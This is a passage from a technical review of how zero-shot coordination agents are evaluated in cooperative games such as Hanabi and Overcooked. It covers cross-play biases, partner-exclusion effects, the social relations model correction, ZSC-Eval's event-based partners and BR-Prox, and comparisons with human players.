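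Zero-shot coordination is about the return that a pair earns, but in this study a person's rating of an agent had a correlation of only 0.20 with the points they earned together. People seem to have reacted strongly to visible blunders. Excluding the random bot, an agent's rating was about nine points lower, on a scale that ends at 35, for each additional percentage point of moves in which it discarded a card it knew to be playable. An average score can hide such moves if the rest of the agent's play makes up for them.

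### When every good method gets nearly full marks

For several years, same-method cross-play scores in Hanabi at least separated good methods from bad ones, but they have now nearly reached the maximum. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) reached this level with plain PPO by increasing one setting, the entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for not becoming too certain about any action. This bonus is usually small. A large one keeps agents from committing early to an arbitrary convention. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action, which recovers most of the skill it would otherwise lose because of the bonus.

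| Players | Small bonus, own copies | Small bonus, other seeds | Large bonus, own copies | Large bonus, other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The small bonus is 0.01 and the large one is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. In the two-player game, the previous record with other seeds was 24.30, and some decks make a perfect 25 impossible. The leading methods are now within about 0.15 points of one another. The margins of error are small enough that such differences can be statistically significant, but the differences are far too small to indicate which method would do better with an unfamiliar partner of another kind.

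Forkel and colleagues also prove that in an idealised setting a large enough bonus always leads to the same policy, whatever the starting point. As with OBL, though, runs can agree on a poor policy. The researchers changed the penalty for revealing the animal in the cat-and-dog signalling game to 8 points. Revealing is still the best plan for strangers, with a return of 2, but agents trained with a bonus large enough to prevent private codes learned to leave the game for 1 point. These agents are perfectly compatible with each other but score half of what they could. In Yokai, the gap between copies and other seeds closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

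The size of the bonus also matters under the stricter definition of the problem, in which designers share only high-level ideas and so couldn't agree on a parameter value. Two teams that agreed on "PPO with an entropy bonus" might get 15.45 or 24.45 points in the two-player game, depending on the bonus each picked. Agents trained with different bonuses worked together almost perfectly as long as both bonuses were large and fairly similar. Designers would therefore have to share at least the advice to set the bonus high.

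Recent work with language models shows that an agent's Hanabi score with partners from the same method is now a poor guide to how well it plays with others. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents a written description of human players' conventions and had them write Hanabi programs. These programs scored lower than the strongest earlier methods, both with their own copies and with separately written programs, but they did better with Will-Hanabi, a bot from the Hanabi community that follows the same conventions. The programs had an advantage because the coding agents had read the conventions Will-Hanabi follows, but choosing its partner by same-method score would still have led to the wrong choice.

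The researchers then used the written programs to guide ordinary self-play training. The resulting agents matched the strongest methods in same-method cross-play. They also had the highest scores with Will-Hanabi and with the human-like bots of the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which learned from records of people's games. So methods that score equally in same-method cross-play can score differently with partners that play like people.

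The measure is still useful where methods have room to improve. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, self-play agents average −81 points when paired with agents from other seeds, which is enough to rule out self-play. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 average 172.

But two separately trained programs of this kind share much more than two networks that start from random numbers. Each run starts a new session with no access to earlier programs, but every session uses the same language model, with the same weights and the same tendencies from its original training. Chirra and colleagues partly address this concern by pairing programs from different companies' models, and these programs were also compatible.

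### Which claim each score supports

Same-method partners are therefore a fair test of some claims and an unfair test of others.

| Partners in the test | Claim that a high score supports |
|---|---|
| The same code with new seeds | Separate runs of this code learn compatible behaviour |
| Separate implementations of the same method | Designers who agree on the method, but not on the details, can expect their agents to cooperate |
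| Agents from other methods | The agent can cooperate with the particular methods in the pool |
| People | The agent can cooperate with people like the participants |

Each step down the table requires new evidence. Wolski and colleagues have provided it for Other-Play in Yokai, for the step from new seeds to new implementations. OBL in Hanabi failed the step to other methods in the Any-Play pool, even though people later rated OBL agents among the best partners. A high score with new seeds alone supports only the claim that a method solves the designers' problem for that code, not that the agent cooperates with "unseen partners" in general.

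## Why leaving out an agent's own partners is also unfair

An obvious way to stop familiar partners from inflating an agent's score is to leave them out of it. Wang and colleagues warn that this might "compromise the control conditions of experiments", and in their appendix they call it potentially unfair, but they don't explain why. The control condition is that every method is tested with the same partners, which matters because some partners are easier to work with than others.

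### How a helpful partner counts against its own method

Take K methods, each of which supplies one ego agent and one evaluation partner. A simple model of the return when agent *i* plays with partner *j* is

R(i, j) = m + a(i) + b(j), plus a bonus c when i = j

Here m is a baseline, a(i) is the ego agent's skill with partners in general, and b(j) is how easy partner *j* is to work with. The bonus c is what an agent gains from playing with its own method's partner. If every agent plays with all K partners, its average is

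m + a(i) + (average b) + c/K

Only a(i) differs between methods, so the difference between methods *i* and *k* is a(i) − a(k). Every score is too high by the familiarity bonus, but the comparison is fair. If each agent skips its own partner, its average over the other K − 1 is

m + a(i) + [(sum of all b) − b(i)] / (K − 1)

and the difference between the two methods becomes

a(i) − a(k) − [b(i) − b(k)] / (K − 1)

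The last term is the bias. A method that produces an easy partner lends it to every competitor but can't use it itself.

In this invented example, m is 100 and the bonus is 30. The agents from methods X, Y and Z have skills of 10, 5 and 0. X's partner adds 20 points for any agent that plays with it, and the other two partners add nothing.

| Agent | With X's partner | With Y's partner | With Z's partner | Average of all three | Average without its own partner |
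|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 160 | 110 | 110 | 126.7 | 110 |
| Y | 125 | 135 | 105 | 121.7 | 115 |
| Z | 120 | 100 | 130 | 116.7 | 110 |

X has the most skilful agent and ranks first when all partners count. When each agent's own partner is left out, Y ranks first and X ties with Z, which has the least skilful agent of the three. This happens because Y and Z still play half of their games with X's helpful partner, while X no longer plays any with it.

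The full average ranks the three methods correctly here only because they all gain the same 30 points from familiarity. If the gain differs between methods, the full average has its own error of [c(i) − c(k)]/K. Leaving out an agent's own partners removes this error but introduces another, so it helps, roughly, only when methods differ more in how much they gain from familiarity than in how helpful their partners are.

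Some partners are more helpful than others. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* plots the Hanabi scores of several methods with the same 40 partners, and the partners that are easy or hard for one method tend to be easy or hard for the others.

In the MAZE results, almost every competitor scored best with the MAZE-trained partner. If Xue and colleagues had left that partner out of only MAZE's average, MAZE would have scored 85.8 points and come third, behind FCP (92.1) and TrajeDi (90.5), whose averages would still have included it. Leaving it out of every method's average puts MAZE more than 17 points ahead of both.

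### When the order can change

Method *i* ranks below a less skilled method *k* if *i*'s partner leads *k*'s partner in helpfulness by more than K − 1 times *i*'s lead in skill. In the example with three methods, X leads Y by 5 in skill and X's partner leads Y's by 20 in helpfulness, which is more than twice 5. With six methods, X would have kept first place.

Many experiments use the same agents as both players and partners, in games where it hardly matters who counts as the ego agent. Then R(i, j) equals R(j, i), and under the simple model an agent that is 5 points more skilful is also 5 points more helpful. Leaving out an agent's own partners can't reverse the ranking, but it multiplies every difference in score by (K − 2)/(K − 1), so differences shrink by half with three methods and by a quarter with five.

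When a pool contains only two methods and each is scored only with the other, they always tie because both scores come from the same games. This happens with the other-algorithm score that Ni and colleagues define, since it averages over both seatings.

The shrinkage appears in real Hanabi data from Yu and colleagues, who tested agents from three self-play methods (IQL, SAD and VDN), each with the other two methods' agents. IQL averaged 12.39 points and SAD 11.32, a difference of 1.07. Half of each average comes from games between IQL and SAD, which add the same amount to both, assuming it makes no difference who starts. The whole difference therefore comes from the games with VDN agents, where IQL averaged about 2.14 points more than SAD.

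The bias can be worse in larger teams. In Multi-Destination Spread, where four agents have to reach four different goals, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* pairs one ego agent with three partners from another method. If each agent adds a fixed amount to the team's return, depending on how good its method is, the three partners together matter three times as much as the ego agent. Leaving out own partners then multiplies the true differences between methods by 1 − 3/(K − 1), where K is the number of methods. With six methods, as in the paper, two fifths of each difference remains. With four methods, all would tie, and with three, the worst method would rank first.

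Real agents in this game get in each other's way, so their contributions don't simply add up. Still, the calculation suggests that if agents trained with SBC, the paper's own method, are good partners as well as good ego agents, the paper's average understates SBC's lead because it excludes same-method games. The same applies to the E3T results when same-method games are left out, since every competitor still plays with E3T's agents and E3T doesn't.

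### Comparing methods on shared partners

The simplest fix is to exclude a partner from the whole comparison if it is familiar to any of the methods being compared. Comparing all K methods at once this way would leave no partners, but comparing two at a time works. In the invented example, X and Y can be compared using only Z's partner, with which X beats Y by 110 to 105. X beats Z by 110 to 100 with Y's partner, and Y beats Z by 125 to 120 with X's partner. All three differences match the true differences in skill.

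But each comparison now uses a different set of partners, so the results may not form a ranking. X could beat Y with one partner, Y could beat Z with another, and Z could beat X with a third. With only three methods, each comparison also uses just one partner.

Yu and colleagues test all the methods within a family with the same partners. Their training scheme, SBRT, randomly replaces some of the training partner's moves. They tested plain IQL, IQL with Other-Play and IQL with SBRT with the same VDN and SAD agents, so it is fair to compare plain IQL's 12.39 points with the 13.25 for IQL with SBRT. SAD with SBRT scored almost the same, 13.19, but its partners were IQL and VDN agents. IQL agents were the easier partners in this experiment, which probably raised the score of SAD with SBRT relative to that of IQL with SBRT.

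Removing a partner for everyone also changes what the pool tests. The scores that Teiletche and colleagues report for each of their four scripted cooks show how much can depend on one partner:

| Scripted cook | PopPlay | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|
| Loads the pot, never starts it or serves | 36 | 11 |
| Loads and starts the pot, never serves | 341 | 81 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves | 53 | 112 |

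PopPlay leads CoMeDi on average, 121 to 86. Without the cook that loads and starts the pot, CoMeDi would lead 88 to 47. If one method's agent had trained with that cook, removing it for both would have been fair in that both would have had the same partners, but it would also have removed the main test of whether an agent can take over the serving.

### Bringing in partners from outside

A pool of partners from outside every method's training population avoids the problem, since no partners have to be left out, but it takes extra work to build. Teiletche and colleagues had to design four scripted partners for each of their four games. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) instead uses trained partners with varied preferences. For each kitchen in one of its games, the 12 evaluation partners come from a set of 60 candidates. Testing an agent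 takes only 120 episodes, ten with each partner, five from each starting position. Most of the work is in producing the candidates, but later experiments can reuse the finished evaluation set.

### Estimating skill and helpfulness separately

Evaluators can also keep the incomplete table and correct for the bias. Psychologists face the same gap when members of a group rate one another but not themselves, and their standard tool is the social relations model. As *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model* explains, the model splits each rating into an overall mean, an effect of the person judging, an effect of the person judged, and a remainder specific to the pair. The first three parts correspond to m, a and b.

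*Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components* gives a formula for the individual effects when the diagonal is empty. Applied to K methods, the estimate of an agent's skill relative to the average is

(K − 1)² / [K(K − 2)] × row mean + (K − 1) / [K(K − 2)] × column mean − (K − 1) / (K − 2) × grand mean

The row mean is the average score of the method's agent with other methods' partners, and the column mean is the average score of other agents with the method's partner. A high column mean shows that the partner is helpful, so the formula gives the method credit for the help its own agent missed because it wasn't tested with that partner.

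In the example, X has a row mean of 110 and a column mean of 122.5, and the grand mean is 111.7. The formula gives X a score of 4/3 × 110 + 2/3 × 122.5 − 2 × 111.7, which is 5. Y gets 0 and Z gets −5. These scores are the true skills of 10, 5 and 0 minus their average, so X ranks first again. With only two methods the formula would divide by zero, because two results aren't enough to tell whether a high return came from a skilful agent or a helpful partner.

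The estimate is unbiased only if the effects of an agent's skill and its partner's helpfulness are additive. Three methods allow one check, which compares two sums. The first adds the returns of X with Y's partner, Y with Z's and Z with X's. The second adds the returns of X with Z's partner, Z with Y's and Y with X's. If the effects are additive, the two sums are equal, and here both are 335. The check is uninformative in a game where R(i, j) equals R(j, i), because the sums are then always equal. More methods allow stronger checks. For example, five methods give 20 results from which to estimate nine quantities.

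Coordination games often violate this assumption, because the remainder includes whether two players share a convention. In the signalling game with the cat and the dog, an agent with a private code earns 10 points with one partner and −10 with another. No pair of numbers for skill and helpfulness can describe both results, and the agent's estimated skill would depend on which codes happened to be common in the pool.

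Psychologists also use the model for a different purpose. Kenny explains in *Mathematics of the SRM* that the model treats people as a random sample and is mainly used to estimate how much they vary, not any particular person's effect. Someone comparing five methods wants to estimate the effect of each one, and needs to report how uncertain each estimate is.

### Reporting the scores separately

Researchers can also publish one score with seen partners and another with unseen ones, as Teiletche and colleagues do. This takes little extra work and leaves out neither result, but researchers can't use the scores with seen partners to rank methods, because each method has its own training partners. In the game where two players have to meet at a landmark, MEP averaged lower with its training partners (1.32) than with the scripted ones (1.45), perhaps only because its training partners were harder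 to work with.

Scores with unseen partners can rank the methods only if every method is tested with the same partners. If the "unseen" column includes every method except the agent's own, the missing partner still biases the comparison. Wang and colleagues divide each return by the best possible return with that partner, which reduces the part of the bias that comes from differences in the partners' ability.

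### Relatives that stay in the pool

Removing a method's own agents from the test pool still leaves agents trained by similar methods. Yu and colleagues found that Hanabi scores rise with the similarity between training and test partners, so an agent can have an advantage when many of its test partners come from similar methods, even if none come from its own.

Early results in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) suggest the same thing. The paper creates varied partners by giving them limits on perception and movement taken from research on human physiology. Agents trained with these partners did no worse when the researchers changed the procedure that generates partners, whereas PBT and FCP agents did.

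Such relationships can be hard to see from a score's name. In a small guessing game, Ni and colleagues used MEP to create both the training partners and a separate set of test partners, which were new to the agent. They report the result as an inter-algorithm score, even though both sets came from the same algorithm.

Lucas and Allen discuss this problem in their Any-Play paper. Their other-algorithm score excludes only agents trained with the method being tested. Of the 104 agents they obtained from earlier researchers, 74 build on SAD, and so do all 24 of their own. Their best method, SAD + AUX + Any-Play, therefore faces 116 agents from other methods, 86 of them based on SAD. OBL faces 123 agents, none trained with OBL.

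If playing with a relative raised an agent's score by 2 points on average, SAD + AUX + Any-Play would gain about 1.5 points overall and OBL would gain nothing. That gain would exceed the 1.1-point lead of SAD + AUX + Any-Play over the runners-up, but they are also based on SAD and would gain a similar amount. The gain would be far too small to explain the nine-point lead over OBL, which would require a bonus of about 12 points per relative.

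### The one-sided score

Lucas and Allen added a one-sided score to keep the pool from favouring methods designed for zero-shot coordination. It tests these methods only with agents from IQL, VDN and SAD, which were not designed for zero-shot coordination.

| Method | Other-algorithm score | One-sided score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD + AUX + Any-Play | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| SAD + Any-Play | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| SAD + AUX | 13.1 | 5.9 |
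| SAD + Other-Play | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD + AUX + Other-Play | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| OBL | 5.2 | 1.0 |

All six methods play with the same partners, and none plays with its own agents, so the one-sided score removes the bias described at the start. But most of the methods still play with related agents, because 25 of the 50 partners are SAD agents by the paper's model counts, and every method in the table except OBL builds on SAD.

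The choice of pool can change an agent's rank. SAD + Any-Play ranks fifth by the other-algorithm score but second by the one-sided score. Lucas and Allen report a correlation of 0.89 between the two scores, but that is mostly due to OBL, which ranks last on both. Without OBL, the correlation recalculated from the table is about 0.3.

Lucas and Allen argue that building on SAD gave their agents no unfair advantage. Plain SAD scores lower than IQL and VDN, whether partners were trained with the same method or a different one, even though the pool contains many SAD-based agents. They think Any-Play might have done even better if built on VDN.

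This argument is weaker than it looks, because SAD agents could be poor at coordination and still benefit from their relatives. Their score would be low, but even lower in a pool with fewer relatives. A proper test would compare the scores of SAD-based and unrelated agents twice, first when both play with SAD-based partners and then when both play with unrelated partners. If SAD-based agents do relatively better with SAD-based partners, their relatives are helping them. Lucas and Allen ran all the games needed for this test but published only the averages.

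Those averages give some support to both sides. SAD agents do worse with one another (4.5 points) than with other methods' agents. If agents don't share conventions even with others trained by the same method, they are unlikely to gain much from being paired with agents trained by related methods. However, this may be true only of these particular SAD agents. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, SAD agents averaged 14.12 with each other, and they scored higher than VDN agents both with partners from their own method and with partners from other algorithms.

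The auxiliary task (AUX) seems a more likely source of familiarity. Adding it to SAD + Any-Play raises the other-algorithm score by 3.9 points but the one-sided score by only 1.0. Adding it to SAD + Other-Play raises the other-algorithm score by 0.9 and lowers the one-sided score by 0.2. The full pool contains 49 agents trained with this task and the one-sided pool contains none, so the task seems to help mainly with partners that were also trained with it. Some of the difference may reflect the lower scores in the one-sided pool, which leave less room for differences between methods.

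Adding Any-Play to SAD + AUX raises the other-algorithm score by 1.1 points and the one-sided score by 1.5, so its benefit doesn't depend on partners trained with the auxiliary task. The evidence that Any-Play improves SAD-based agents is therefore stronger than the evidence that these agents are the best partners for strangers in general.

Evaluators could limit the influence of a large family by averaging within each family first and then across families. They would need a way to decide which agents belong to the same family, since shared code is only a rough guide. Ni and colleagues use a measure for training partners that could also work here. They divide the return that two pairs of agents earn after swapping partners by the return they earn without swapping, and group the pairs with high ratios. However, this measure would group together agents that cooperate well with everyone, even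 if they play very differently.

### The one-sided score in a later experiment

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (November 2025) uses the one-sided score to test a method called ScaPT. Population methods normally train a separate network for each partner, which takes a lot of memory. ScaPT instead uses one network for the whole population. The partners share most of its parameters, and each has a small module of its own. An extra training term discourages the modules from choosing the same actions.

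The 40 test partners come from IQL, VDN, SAD and SAD + AUX. Lucas and Allen had put SAD + AUX on the other side of the line, among the methods designed for zero-shot coordination, so the one-sided scores in the two papers aren't comparable. These are the averages for two-player Hanabi:

| Method | Same-method score | One-sided score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-Play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
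| OBL | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| TrajeDi | 15.95 | 14.13 |
| MEP | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 | 15.95 |

OBL again has the highest same-method score and the lowest one-sided score. The paper concludes that OBL lacks genuine zero-shot coordination ability, but that conclusion is too strong for a test with 40 partners from four closely related methods. The paper itself warns that such partners can't represent all possible strangers and that the results may be biased.

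However, being related to the test partners isn't enough for a high score. The self-play agents learned in much the same way as the test partners but scored about half as much as ScaPT.

ScaPT's clearest advantage is in five-player Hanabi on a server with limited memory. The memory limit restricted TrajeDi and MEP to one partner, and they scored 4.22 and 6.69 on the one-sided test. ScaPT could train with up to eight partners and scored 11.39. When all three used the shared network, MEP led ScaPT by 0.9 points with two partners, but ScaPT led MEP by 2.5 with five.

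In the two-player game, ScaPT leads MEP by only 0.31 points, and the paper gives each method's score a margin of about ±3 points. Much of that margin may come from some partners being easier than others, which affects both methods alike. Both methods played with the same 40 partners, so comparing them partner by partner would have cancelled out these differences. The paper doesn't report such a comparison, so the two methods are best treated as tied.

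## Partners built outside every competitor's population

Most of the problems with cross-play arise because the competing methods supply the test partners. ZSC-Eval (Wang et al., NeurIPS 2024) builds its partners separately and tests every method with the same ones, none of which any competitor has trained with. These partners may still differ from those an agent will really meet, or resemble some competitors' training partners more than others'.

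### How ZSC-Eval builds its partners

Wang and colleagues assume that designers can describe an agent's future partners by the rewards those partners try to earn. They list events that can happen in a game, such as picking up an onion or standing still, and sample a set of weights that turns some of the events into bonuses or penalties. At each step the partner's reward is

r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + w · φ(s, a)

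where s is the state of the game, a is the players' actions, r is the ordinary game reward, φ records which events have just happened, and w holds the weights. In Overcooked, putting an ingredient in the pot can have a weight of −20, 0, 3 or 10, and fetching a dish −20, 0 or 10. At most three weights can differ from zero, which rules out very odd partners, and the ordinary reward stays in the sum to discourage sabotage. For example, a partner with a weight of −20 on serving gains nothing when it serves a soup itself (20 − 20), but it still gains 20 when its teammate serves one. It therefore has a reason to leave the serving to its teammate.

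For each set of weights, the researchers train two agents together. One receives the altered reward and becomes the candidate partner. The other receives only the ordinary reward, so it learns an approximate best response to that partner. The researchers discard any candidate that can't deliver a single soup when paired with its best response, which leaves up to 194.

Many of these candidates call for much the same teamwork, and an average over all of them would favour agents that happen to be good at the most common kind. Wang and colleagues therefore choose a small subset. They count how often each event happens when a best response plays with its partner, and write the average counts as a list of numbers θ. They compare the best responses to partners *i* and *j* by

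K(i, j) = θ(i) · θ(j)

and measure the diversity of a subset of partners by the determinant of the matrix K for that subset. The determinant is zero if two best responses have identical counts, and it grows as their counts point in more different directions.

Suppose there are only two events, loading an onion and serving a soup. The best response to partner 1 loads six onions and serves nothing, written (6, 0). The best response to partner 2 is (0, 2), and the best response to partner 3 is (6, 1). For partners 1 and 2, the determinant is 36 × 4 − 0² = 144. For partners 1 and 3, it is 36 × 37 − 36² = 36. The rule selects the first pair, because partners 1 and 3 both mainly need someone to load onions.

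There are too many possible subsets to check them all, so ZSC-Eval draws subsets at random, with probability proportional to the determinant, and keeps the best one it finds. The measure cannot rank subsets that contain more partners than there are counted events, because their determinant is always zero. High counts also raise the determinant, even if the behaviour is no more varied. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, which borrows the procedure, first divides each count by the largest one among the candidates so that common events don't dominate.

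Wang and colleagues tested this rule on 176 candidates for Coordination Ring. It selected partners with more varied best responses than a rule based on the partners' own behaviour did, which was expected because it maximises that variety. The chosen partners also used the counter more often. This result is more informative because it suggests that the rule selects styles of play that the other one leaves out.

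Finally, the researchers add a less skilled version of each chosen partner, taken from an earlier point in its training when the best response earned about half as much with it. The pools then have 20 partners in most kitchens and 30 in two kitchens where the players' sides differ.

### Scoring an agent against the best response

The score that Wang and colleagues use to allow for partners of different ability, mentioned earlier, is best-response proximity, or BR-Prox:

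BR-Prox(e) = average over partners q of J(e, q) / J(BR(q), q)

where *e* is the ego agent, J is the average return and BR(*q*) is the best response to *q*. Here is an invented example with two partners and two ego agents:

| Partner | Return of its best response | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 200 | 120 (0.60) | 160 (0.80) |
| Weak | 60 | 54 (0.90) | 24 (0.40) |
| Average | | 87 (0.75) | 92 (0.60) |

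B has the higher average return because it does well with the partner that makes high returns possible. A has the higher BR-Prox because it comes closer, on average, to the best return possible with each partner. BR-Prox is the better measure of how well an agent adapts, but a designer who only wants the most soups from this mixture of partners should still choose B.

Wang and colleagues split their partners into a stronger and a weaker half and found that the methods they tested had lower BR-Prox with the stronger half, a weakness that raw returns tend to hide. Training with a larger population also helped less with the stronger partners. The researchers suspect that the methods don't produce enough different kinds of expert to practise with.

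The best responses are also trained agents, and may score below the true maximum. If one does, every competitor's score with that partner is too high by the same factor. This gives the partner too much weight in the average, but doesn't change which competitor does best with it.

The choice of average matters more. Wang and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This makes results more stable with only a few training runs, but it can hide complete failures. An agent that scores 0.8 with 15 partners and 0 with the other five has an ordinary mean of 0.6 and an interquartile mean of 0.8. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting the range of the middle half of the scores, but that range would leave out the same five failures. Researchers testing cooperation with strangers ought to report the lowest scores as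 well.

### The check against people

Wang and colleagues compared their results with games played by people. They recruited 152 participants through a university platform and obtained valid data from 145, aged 18 to 35. Seventy had played the commercial version of Overcooked. Each person played with seven agents in both Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, making 14 games of about a minute each. The agents appeared in random order, and participants could tell them apart only by the colour of their hats.

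The published comparison ranks five methods by their scores with people and with three kinds of artificial partner. The second-to-last column gives the paper's rank correlation with the human results, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The last column gives that correlation recalculated without self-play.

| Kitchen and partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation | Without self-play |
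|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring: people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | | |
| ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Trained self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Counter Circuit: people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | | |
| ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Trained self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

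Self-play came last in every row, so including it raises all the correlations without helping to tell the partner types apart. In Counter Circuit, the ranking of the other four methods with self-play partners is nearly the reverse of their ranking with people, mainly because of COLE. COLE came fourth with people in both kitchens, but second and first with self-play partners. Its training includes some self-play, which may have made these partners more familiar to it, though the ranks alone can't establish that.

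The evidence that ZSC-Eval is better than the human proxy is much weaker. The two gave identical rankings in Coordination Ring, and in Counter Circuit they differed only in that the proxy swapped HSP and MEP. With four methods, a random order has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human one exactly, so the perfect correlation in one kitchen is encouraging but could be partly luck. Ranks also leave out the size of the differences, and two methods with almost equal scores can easily swap ranks.

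The human ranking may not carry over to other versions of these methods. In Li and colleagues' study, described earlier, COLE earned more with people in Counter Circuit than its competitors, including FCP and MEP. Wang and colleagues ranked it below both. They trained their own version of COLE and, to save time, replaced its method for identifying members that cooperate badly with a simpler ranking by reward. Different players or training settings could also explain the reversal.

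### The competitor that trains on similar partners

One of the competitors, HSP, trains with event-based partners much like those in the test. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) introduced HSP to model human habits through an extra reward that the ego agent can't see. HSP keeps the half of its event-based partners that vary most. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, the ego agent then trains with a mixture of these partners and partners from MEP. ZSC-Eval also takes its main code and most of its training settings from HSP.

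HSP ranked first in 13 of the 27 Overcooked comparisons (48%), which cover nine kitchens with three population sizes each. MEP ranked first in eight. Their average ranks, calculated from the published percentages, are 2.0 for HSP and 2.4 for MEP. The 27 comparisons are not independent, because each kitchen counts three times with the same test partners.

HSP may rank first because its varied practice made it more adaptable, or because that practice resembled the test. Its ranks with people limit how much that resemblance can explain. In Coordination Ring, HSP came third with people and second with ZSC-Eval's partners, so the resemblance might have gained it one place. But HSP also came second with the human proxy, which was trained on recordings of people, not on event-based rewards. In Counter Circuit, HSP came first with both people and ZSC-Eval's partners. Its rank with people suggests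 real skill, but the ranks can't show whether the resemblance also helped, because HSP couldn't have placed any higher.

The results with human partners therefore support HSP's first place in one kitchen but not the other, and there are no human data for the remaining seven. The football exercise adds a little evidence. Wang and colleagues built partners for it with rewards for passing, catching and shooting, and HSP had no lead. It scored 0.80, TrajeDi 0.81, and FCP and MEP 0.78 each, with margins of error of about ±0.07 or ±0.08. If resemblance between training and test partners gave HSP a large advantage in every game, HSP should have led here too.

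A more direct test would retrain HSP without giving any of its practice partners a bonus or penalty for handling dishes, then measure its lead over MEP with test partners that have such a bonus or penalty and with those that don't. MEP is a useful control because HSP trains with MEP partners plus event-based ones. The lead should be about the same with both groups if it comes from general adaptability, but smaller with the partners trained to seek or avoid dishes if it comes from familiarity. Comparing the lead, instead of HSP's score alone, allows for the possibility that those partners are harder to work with.

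Another test would need no new training. For every test partner, researchers could find the most similar set of reward weights in HSP's training pool and check whether HSP's lead over MEP falls as the distance between the two sets grows. Similar weights can lead to different behaviour, so researchers could also compare the best responses' event counts. Wang and colleagues report neither test, and HSP's 48% is best read as including an unknown, probably modest, familiarity bonus.

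Shared code is another source of resemblance between competitors and test partners. Wang and colleagues trained all of them in one code base, mostly with the same settings. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but a partner built by another team might be harder for every method to coordinate with. Wolski and colleagues found that changing the implementation made almost no difference, though they tested this only with Other-Play in Yokai.

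### How later work has used the method

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* is a good example of keeping training and test partners apart. It introduces PIP, a method for games where the partner is often out of sight. For Burrito, the cooking game it mainly uses, the researchers defined nine habits, such as washing plates or taking rice, and either rewarded or penalised each one. They grouped the habits in threes, which gives eight combinations per group and 24 candidate partners, and chose 12 with ZSC-Eval's rule.

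PIP's practice partners come from a model that learned to imitate MEP agents. None of the six competing methods trains with event-based partners either, so the test doesn't favour one of them the way ZSC-Eval may favour HSP. PIP averaged 249 points in the most open kitchen, compared with 166 for the next best method. In Forced Coordination, its lead of 25.4 to 24.0 was far smaller than the margin of error. The paper reports raw rewards instead of BR-Prox, so partners that allow high scores have more influence on these averages. PIP also came out ahead of the two competitors tested in a separate study with 66 people.

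In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) chose the training and test partners from the same initial pool, using different selection rules, and described the test partners as unseen. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to infer a partner's habits from earlier games and respond accordingly. It learned from recorded games between event-based partners and their best responses.

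This is a reasonable test of whether the agent can recognise new combinations of habits that resemble those it knows. The comparison with MEP is less fair, because that competitor never trains with event-based partners. HSP, another competitor, does train with them, so *CooT*'s comparison with HSP is easier to interpret. The agent also improves over several games with the same partner, so only its first game tests zero-shot coordination.

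The overlap will probably become more common, because a good source of varied partners is useful for both training and testing. Ni and colleagues now use randomly altered rewards to build a varied population of training partners for Overcooked. An agent from their method would have the same possible advantage in ZSC-Eval as HSP. A way of building test partners remains independent only as long as competitors don't use it for training.

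Chirra and colleagues, citing ZSC-Eval, make the more basic criticism that a pool can be diverse and unseen without representing the partners an agent is likely to meet in the real world. They therefore used only partners derived from human play for their tests with outside agents. Wang and colleagues accept much of this, acknowledging that somebody has to choose the events by hand, that a list of events is hard to complete, and that rewards for events may not fully describe real partners.

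The list used for Overcooked leaves an important gap by giving zero weight to putting things on the counter. No partner receives a bonus or penalty for it, although some learn to use the counter for other reasons. Gessler and colleagues describe people playing with trained agents through a public web page. If a person left plates on several counters, the agents could get stuck in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion. This happened even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, where self-play agents lose almost nothing when paired with each other.

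### People, proxies, scripts and hidden partners

Event-based partners are one of several ways to test an agent with partners from outside its training population, and the table compares the main ones. The last row is about who holds the partners, and those partners can be of any type.

| Partners | Independence from the competitors | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Complete | A new study for every new agent | Real behaviour, but only of the people recruited |
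| Proxies that imitate people | High, unless a competitor learned from the same recordings | Recordings are expensive, further tests are cheap | Weak in situations missing from the recordings |
| Rule-based agents | High | An expert has to write each one | Only the styles that somebody wrote |
| Event-based partners | High, except for methods that train in the same way | Cheap once somebody has listed the events | Broad, but limited to the listed events |
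| Hidden partners held by a third party | Designers can't train or tune with them | Mostly borne by the third party | Depends on what the third party built |

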